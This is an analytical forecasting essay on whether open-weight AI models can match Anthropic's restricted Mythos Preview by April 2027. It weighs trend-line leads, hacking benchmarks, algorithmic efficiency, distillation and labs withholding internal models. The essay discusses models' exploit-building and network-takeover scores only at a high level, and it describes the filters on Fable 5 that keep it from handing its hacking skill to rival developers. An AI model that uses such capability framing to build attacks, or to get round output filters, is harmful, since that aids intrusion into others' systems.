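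Part of the case for such spending is that customers are paying for the results. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration needn't mean that any company sped up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

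Suppose one company has $10 billion in revenue, which multiplies by 3.5 each year, and another has $1 billion, which multiplies by 10. Their combined revenue multiplies by 4.1 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate can never exceed that of the faster-growing company. For Todd, the crucial question is therefore whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

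By autumn, investors were less sure that the spending would pay off. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

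A fall in share prices slows AI only if it leads companies to order less hardware, and even then with a delay. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, reported in mid-November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. Most of the machines that will train models in early 2027 are already installed or on order, so a lasting loss of investor confidence would matter much more for 2028 than for a forecast that comes due in April 2027.

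Physical limits work on a similar timescale. Even a well-funded company has to wait for chip factories, buildings and grid connections, and more money shortens those waits only a little. Politics can lengthen them. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

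Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. If compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of growth, then at the doubled pace methods contribute three units and compute still contributes one. If growth in compute then halved, the total would fall from 4 units to 3.5, which is still 1.75 times the old pace. The true loss would be larger, since researchers would also have less compute for experiments. If METR is right about where the speed-up comes from, a drop in investment would slow the frontier noticeably but not return it to its 2024 pace.

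### The record of the forecasters

Most forecasts of AI progress in recent years have been too low. In his October review of 18 months of forecasts, Benjamin Todd found the largest errors among the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

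METR's findings about Anthropic surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Forecasters then quickly moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The group now puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

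*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other people, along with the views of many sceptics. The revisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them respond to the same METR report and would all be wrong if METR had overestimated the speed-up.

Such dates are also very sensitive to single assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn took the AI Futures Project's model, with one author's settings from August, and changed only how fast research skill improves as general capability rises. That moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Subtracting that year and a half from the November forecasts would be a mistake, since those already include evidence that AI is speeding up research.

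Most of the past misses could have a single cause, so they are not a good reason to assume that the new forecasts will be too low again. Someone who assumed a doubling time of five months would have predicted a twelvefold increase over 18 months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a 32-fold increase. Every forecast that used the slower rate would then be too low, whether it concerned coding, mathematics or revenue, so a hundred such misses are nearly the same evidence as one. They are a reason to use the faster rate, and a forecaster who already uses it has no error of that kind left to correct.

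A correction can also go too far. The January time-horizon forecast that Cotra soon thought too low had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR's November figure of 27 hours fell well inside that range, though it was measured on harder tasks. Gemini 4 Argon came out five months before the earliest date in FutureSearch's August forecast, if that means the 10th percentile, but the model was weak enough that FutureSearch didn't expect Google to lead the Artificial Analysis index until around November 2027. Anyone who took the early release as a sign that Google was about to take the lead would have overestimated its progress in capability.

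The current pace is a sensible central estimate until April 2027, though the frontier is more likely to speed up than to stop suddenly. A speedup would matter less for the open-weight part of the new-baseline claim than for the frontier part, because Mythos Preview's scores are fixed and faster progress at Anthropic doesn't change the target open developers have to reach. They will reach it sooner only if AI speeds up their research too, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly to avoid helping them.

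## Deciding whether a restricted model is ahead of the trend

How long open developers need to match Mythos Preview depends on how far ahead of the trend it was. Suppose closed models improve along a straight line and open-weight models follow the same line six months later. Open developers will then match a closed model on the line after six months. If a closed model has a score that the line would not reach for another five months, matching it could take about eleven months, nearly all of the year that the new-baseline claim allows. Estimates of how far ahead Mythos Preview was range from a few weeks to seven months.

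### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic used its own version of the ECI. According to the model's system card, this version was fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To track progress, Anthropic took the best-scoring setting of each of its own models, kept only the models that set a new company record, and plotted them against time.

In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight records up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies about 5.8 points above it. In time, that is:

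> 5.8 points / 13.6 points per year = 0.43 years, or 5.1 months

The Mythos Preview card reports a different number, the slope ratio. To calculate it, Anthropic splits the series at an earlier model, fits one line before the split and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the split at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

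Both ratios describe the same jump. If a model is m months ahead of the line and the split lies t months before its release, the developer has made t + m months of ordinary progress in t months. So:

> slope ratio ≈ 1 + m / t

Splitting the series at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of about 3.6. Splitting it at Opus 4.5, which came out 4.4 months before, gives 2.2, and splitting it a full year before Mythos Preview would give 1.4. Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat because its fitted lines don't pass exactly through each model. The fourfold speed-up implied by the 4.28 ratio therefore describes two months of progress and a single new model. The 5.1-month figure is much more useful for calculating a date because it barely depends on where the series is split.

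The 5.1-month lead is uncertain. Most benchmarks in the fit are too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few hard ones determine its score. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the model scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Even if the trend line is exactly right, that interval puts the lead anywhere from under three months to more than eight. Anthropic also warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

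### One company's line or everyone's

*How good is Mythos?*, published in the newsletter Point Estimate about a month after the announcement, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a lead of five to seven months, but objects that the chart's trend line includes only Anthropic's models. It estimates from published results that Mythos Preview would score 160.35 on Epoch AI's public scale, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers (range −1 to 3.7 months). Replacing a programming benchmark that has many faulty questions, and adding a few benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out, raises the score to 161.5 and the lead to two months (0.3 to 4.5).

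The two lines lead to different answers mainly because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI. On the public scale, Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7. If Mythos Preview belongs at about 161, it is nearly six points above Opus 4.6 but only a little over three above GPT-5.4 Pro, so much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with OpenAI.

Forecasters should choose the trend line that matches the lag they plan to use. Published lags for open models start from the first closed model from any company to reach a score, so the line for all developers is the right one, and the lead in general ability is one or two months. Anthropic's five-month figure measures how far the company departed from its own past trend.

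*How good is Mythos?* also points out that its trend uses the general release date for other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, when ordinary customers could not use it. Using a later date for Mythos Preview would shrink its lead further.

### Seven months or a few weeks in hacking

The dispute is sharper over hacking, which is the reason for the restriction. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of the ECI method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Most measure how well a model builds exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. Others test whether it can take over a simulated network or steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence.

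Epoch AI lowered the maximum score of some tests because even a perfect model could not pass every task on them. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of them let an attacker run their own code. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. That trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

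Point Estimate reached almost the opposite conclusion. It fitted a separate trend to each benchmark, measured how far ahead of that trend each new model was, and took the median across benchmarks. Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th percentile for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

Point Estimate used hacking puzzles and a simulated network from AISI, Microsoft's defence test, and CyberGym, in which a model must crash a program using a flaw described to it. Epoch AI also used these tests, but attributes much of the jump to harder tests of exploit-building, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which came out after the first comparisons.

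In a test where models attack an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 depends heavily on what counts as success. Anthropic gives half marks for partial control of the program and full marks for a complete exploit. Mythos 5 gains at least partial control in 90.0% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 68.8%, but Mythos 5 completes the exploit in 88.4% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a similar contrast probably applied in April, and a test that only checked whether models could crash the browser would have missed most of the difference.

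Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate calls these results the strongest evidence against a large jump, because CyberGym had enough earlier results to establish a trend. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that a model must crash the program through the specific flaw described. Anthropic dropped CyberGym in July for the same reason.

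The ceiling can change the result considerably because the ECI formula uses the odds of success. If 100% is achievable, Mythos Preview's odds are 83.1 to 16.9, only 9% better than GPT-5.5's. If faulty tasks limit even a perfect model to 85%, Mythos Preview scored 1.9 points below the ceiling and GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points below it, which makes Mythos Preview's odds 71% better. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so the CyberGym scores don't rule out a large jump.

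**Compute per attempt.** AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Both had the same token limit, but *How good is Mythos?* notes that GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token. With equal spending, GPT-5.5 would probably have done better.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Some scores in Epoch AI's index come from a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of eight or sixteen attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in five on each task would score 20% with one attempt and about 97% with sixteen. With sixteen attempts, even a much better model could score only about 3 points higher.

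Some of the disagreement also arose because testers used different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some had used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. When AISI tested it, it completed a harder network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A month after the announcement, Point Estimate could still cite Cooling Tower as a test that no model had passed.

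For building exploits, Epoch AI's seven-month estimate is the better one because it rests on harder tests and on the finished model. But its interval is wide, and it does not cover finding flaws, for which Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark. 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a very large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly.

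Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws may therefore have been small, apart from fewer false alarms and better identification of dangerous flaws. A forecast that requires a model to both find and exploit a flaw should use the longer lead, the one for exploitation, because an open-weight model must also be able to do that harder step.

### Where the later models landed

Later releases can show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. The first, Claude Opus 4.7, came nine days after the announcement, and Anthropic conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it, and Opus 4.8 also stayed on that line.

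In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger, and probably also because Anthropic waited longer to evaluate it. If he is right, Anthropic got a higher score by building a bigger model, while its models of ordinary size kept improving at the old rate. However, Opus 4.7 provides little evidence about any lasting acceleration, because it came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development.

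Mythos 5 was a better test. It came out 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and the old line rises by 2.35 points in that time. In Anthropic's June fit, Mythos 5 scored 2.38 points more than Mythos Preview, so its lead over the line was almost the same. If each model had been speeding up work on the next, the lead should have grown. The result also answers most of Point Estimate's objection about dates, because Fable 5 went on general release the same day as Mythos 5. By June, then, a publicly available model was as far above Anthropic's old line as Mythos Preview had been.

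The same calculation works for Mythos 5.1, which scored 2.52 points more than Mythos 5 in the September fit from Anthropic:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Points above Anthropic's old line |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 5.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | More than 2.6 |

The last row is a minimum. The old line had risen by 9 November, so a model only as good as Mythos 5.1 would have been just 2.6 points above it. Mythos 5.2 beat Mythos 5.1 on every test in Anthropic's comparison, so it must be further above the line. The same is true of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model.

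Version 5.2 had to gain about 2.6 points on version 5.1 to keep the full lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the new model moderately more capable, while METR saw a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. A gain of that size seems likely on either description, which would put Fable 5.2 on or above the raised line.

Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. That fits its account of the cause, which attributes the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic based this account on interviews with the people involved but kept the details secret. METR's later finding of a speed-up since October 2025 is harder to explain with a single jump. By the formula for the slope ratio, a lead of 5.1 months spread over a year makes progress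 look 1.4 times as fast. METR estimated about 1.7 times for released models alone, so the jump would explain more than half of the apparent speed-up but not all of it.

Anthropic's cheaper models also caught up faster in some skills than in others. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model to reach the raised line. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* notes that it costs half as much as the Mythos class. In the September fit, it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. But on the Firefox test, Anthropic found that Opus 5 produced a complete exploit in only 52.4% of attempts, against 88.4% for Mythos 5. No Opus model beat a Mythos model on Anthropic's hacking tests until Opus 5.5 did in the autumn. An open-weight model could likewise match Mythos Preview's general score months before it can build attacks equally well.

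## Finding out why open developers catch up

A past lag is a good guide to the next one only if its causes still operate. Open developers have far less computing power than their closed rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined. Such companies still match older closed models within months. The reasons matter for a forecast about Mythos Preview because a closed developer can obstruct only some of them.

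### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They do this through better model designs, cleaner data and better training settings. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress by how much training compute a given level of capability requires. If that amount falls to a sixth in a year, efficiency has risen sixfold.

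Ho and colleagues estimated the rate with a formula that links their capability scale to compute:

> C = k · ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations in its training. k measures the gain from using more compute with the same recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models were used because each has one recipe in several sizes, and the average k was 0.168. This value was then used to calculate b for other models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching each year's gain through compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

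The range around that figure runs from no improvement to 50-fold, mostly because k is so uncertain. The estimate is fourfold a year from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues got ninefold when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

These estimates, converted to the public ECI, imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds about nine points and a year of better methods adds about seven. The frontier rose by roughly 13 points a year, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress.

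Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives methods a larger role in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credits rapid algorithmic progress.

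Public estimates had typically been higher. In a reply to backslashN on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, roughly halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more than 10²⁶.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, a shortage of compute for experiments holds open developers back more than the compute needed for the final training run.

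### An elevenfold gap closed in under six months

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about 11 times fewer. K2.5 scores 148.2 on the ECI, just under GPT-5's 150.0. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer starting from GPT-5's methods would need this long to reach its level on K2.5's budget:

> ln 11.4 / ln 6 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months

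Moonshot published K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out.

Part of the discrepancy arises because K2.5 scored 1.8 points lower than GPT-5, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. The compute ratio at equal performance is then about seven, and the calculation gives 13 months.

The GPT-5 figure is also a guess, which Epoch AI labels "speculative". If OpenAI used a fifth as much compute, sixfold gains would explain the whole interval. Kaplan's disclosure makes such an error more plausible, although it concerned Anthropic's models. Using xAI's Grok 4 as the reference model would change the answer even more. It scores 147.4, and its equally speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is 86 times K2.5's figure. Sixfold gains would take two and a half years to close that gap.

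Sixfold may also be the wrong rate, because it describes improvement among the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly others reduce the training compute needed to reach the same scores. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any model before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

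| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time to close an 11.4-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, first training stage only) | 27 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, most capable models) | 16 months |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, most efficient models) | 13 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 11 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months |

Even the last row gives a longer interval than the actual one. The higher rates are also uncertain, ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold at individual score levels. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 had set some of the starting points, and that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44-fold but didn't change the median. The commenter still agreed that threefold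 was too low a rate for catching up.

A better explanation is that open developers were already more economical when GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI's table has compute estimates for several of their models:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 28 May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
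| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The score rose six points in eight months. Compute grew by less than half over the same period, and that growth accounts for about 1.5 points. The other 4.5 points must have come from better methods, a rate of about seven points a year. That matches the rate expected from sixfold gains, so open developers were not improving their methods unusually fast.

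Open developers did start from a better position. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model three months older, with about an eighth of the estimated compute. Ordinary progress over three months explains a factor of 1.6, which leaves a head start of about fivefold. The same calculation for K2.5 and GPT-5, after correcting for the 1.8 points, leaves threefold. Inflated compute estimates for the closed models could account for part of this. The rest must come from something open developers have that the original developers lacked, and the obvious candidate is the closed models.

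### Published and copied methods

Everyone can use published research, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much compute it saves. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations per model, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two savings multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

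That is far below sixfold, but training K2.5 took more than half a million times as many operations as training these test models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little or not at all in small runs and become more valuable as compute grows. Patel and Han's figure therefore probably understates how much public knowledge helps a company like Moonshot. The same effect puts open developers at a disadvantage against richer competitors, who gain more from the same idea.

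Developers also reconstruct what others have not fully published. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one closed developer jumps ahead and the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and build it into their own models. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Knowing that something works helps a good deal, because a company will then put far more effort into reproducing it.

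Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying makes up for having a tenth of the compute. A follower has to work out which details matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, and closed developers copy from open ones too. But that argument is about who can compete at the frontier. Mythos Preview is a fixed target, so a method that helps everyone equally still brings open developers closer to it.

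### More training on the same base

Post-training lets a developer skip the long first run. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. KrASIA reports that the two share the same base of 743 billion parameters and that Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training. These are the company's own scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
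| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.3 placed second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, an independent ranking on difficult software projects, so the coding gains also showed up outside Z.ai's own tests. The gains were uneven, however. Z.ai had trained the model in long, realistic software projects, and its score on Agents' Last Exam changed by less than five points. Z.ai says the model's skill at building attacks was a by-product of this training. This suggests that a developer can make a model quite good at hacking by training it on coding alone, which bears on Lambert's question of whether hacking is a general or a narrow ability.

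Moonshot took the same route with a larger model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) dates Kimi K3's arrival to mid-July, about fourteen weeks before K3.1 Pro. Between the two models, Moonshot ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas at once. The model's score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose only from 56.0% to 61.2%, but its score for exploiting real flaws more than doubled, even with the hacking material removed.

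Kaplan's data suggest that a developer can make models much more capable without a better base model. They compare capability with pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, 机器之心 reports, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. That gain of 10.5 points in eight months roughly matches Anthropic's usual trend. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

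An open developer with a good base model may therefore be two or three rounds of post-training away from a much better model, and each round seems to take two to four months. Outsiders don't know when more post-training on a given base stops being worthwhile. Anthropic did not rely on post-training alone for Mythos Preview, whose loss of 0.250 was well below that of the Sonnet models.

### The dispute over distillation

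Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), took up the complaint. According to the memorandum, models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but they let foreign companies offer products that look comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

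Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months earlier. He tested GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, on ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios used flaws that his team had found and not made public, so Z.ai could hardly have tuned GLM-5.1 to the test. One of the flaws allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. A model passed only if it found and exploited the flaw by itself. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, and so did Qwen 3.6 Plus, which people suspect was also distilled from Opus 4.6. The previous large Qwen model had done very badly on this test despite good scores on public benchmarks.

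Ten scenarios in one field are enough to refute the claim that a distilled model is always inferior to its source, but not to show that it is as good overall. On the ECI, GLM-5.1 scores 149.9 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.3, so the memorandum may be right about general ability while Lebovic is right about hacking. Beating the source also doesn't show that copying was unimportant. Z.ai could have learned a lot from Claude's answers and then gone further with its own reinforcement learning. If the accusation is true, it did so quickly, releasing GLM-5.1 only two months after Opus 4.6.

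Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation narrows a gap in compute several-fold, but not tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. The gap was wider on hard science questions, where the smaller model scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on the science questions. Distilling R1 can require a modest amount of text, about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

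A several-fold saving is about the size of the head start left over from the compute example. This match is suggestive but weak evidence, because overestimated compute, copied methods and tuning to benchmarks could also explain what is left over. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so a developer that relied heavily on distillation would still need training environments and chips.

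### What could widen the lag

From May 2025 to January 2026, the open-weight models in the table above gained about nine points a year, while frontier models gained 13 or more. Better methods contributed about seven points a year in both groups. The difference between the two rates is roughly what closed developers gained from growing their compute faster, which fits Epoch AI's view that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

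American export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years and could well widen, as American companies filled new data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie of the Chinese company Z.ai had already said the gap might be widening. Smuggled chips and rented foreign servers help Chinese companies keep up.

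Opinion in Washington and the industry was just as divided that summer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cites David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said that China lacked the chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thought it quite possible that Chinese developers had very good models they had not shown anyone.

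Matching Mythos Preview depends on whether an open developer has enough compute to train one model of that class. Nesov estimates that even with the newest methods, a model at the level of Fable 5 might take 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times as many as K2.5 took. The estimate rests on a guess about Fable 5 and ignores any compute saved by distillation. Moonshot had at least enough compute for Kimi K3 and for a large round of post-training three months later. New chip rules or a fall in investment would probably come too late to change much by April 2027.

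**Guarded outputs.** Developers can only distil a model they can query. Open developers had no ordinary access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's filters blocked their access to its hacking skill. These restrictions should therefore have lengthened the lag most in hacking. The effect may have been small, because a model can also practise hacking without a stronger model to learn from, as GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro did. Guarding outputs probably protects abilities better when no program can score them, because a stronger model's answers are then harder to replace.

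**Unpublished methods.** METR found some of the points that Anthropic redacted from its assessment hard even to describe without giving them away. Kaplan's article similarly shows rivals how far Anthropic's loss has fallen but not how to lower their own. Such secrecy lengthens the time a follower spends working out what to copy. It has less effect on the months of training that follow, and none on improvements that open developers find themselves. A closed developer will have more to keep secret as its own AI carries out more of the research.

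## Allowing for decisions to withhold or release

The record of past lags contains only models that somebody chose to release. A closed developer may use a model for months before selling access to it, and an open developer may finish a matching model and keep the file. These choices change the measured lag in opposite directions:

> measured lag = technical gap − closed developer's delay + open developer's delay

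Suppose an open developer can build a model seven months after a closed rival can. If the closed developer takes two months to release its model and the open one takes half a month, the measured lag between releases is five and a half months. If the closed developer waits five months instead, the measured lag drops to two and a half. Open models then appear to be catching up, even though the open developer is still seven months behind in being able to build the model.

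The closed developer announced Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began, so that delay can no longer change. Only the open developers' decisions can still affect when an open model matches it.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Companies often use new models internally before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) notes that this appears to have happened with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It adds that a company may use a model only internally and never release it.

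Developers rarely publish the dates needed to measure how long they hold models before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than six months after training ended. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model 105 days before the public got one, Fable 5.

*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) makes a broader estimate from METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which dates each internal version from the day most employees could use it. It compares the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February to late September. The internal model led by an average of about five points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

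At Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 points a year, a five-point gain takes 4.4 months. At 1.9 times that pace, which is METR's estimate of the recent speed-up, it takes 2.3 months. This is only a partial check on the 105 days, because about half of Brinton's period is the wait for Fable 5. Two to four months is still a reasonable estimate for Anthropic in 2026, but it may be wrong for OpenAI or Google.

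With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month delay means internal models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as public ones can.

The delay could get longer. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. Of the 20 researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would keep the large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, partly so that competitors couldn't distil the original. Others pointed to the pressure to earn money, to leaks, and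 to a culture of boasting about capabilities.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models concentrates power and leaves society less time to react. Some critics want rules to close this gap. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model may help build its successor until it has been public for at least 90 days. Brinton would let companies use only released models in their own research. Either rule would make the public frontier a much better guide to the true one. Until a government adopts one, forecasters should add the two to four months themselves.

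### One model with two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which makes it hard to say when its abilities became public. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the filters, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The public frontier therefore reached Mythos 5's level of general ability on 9 June, but for hacking, most customers got answers from the older Opus 4.8.

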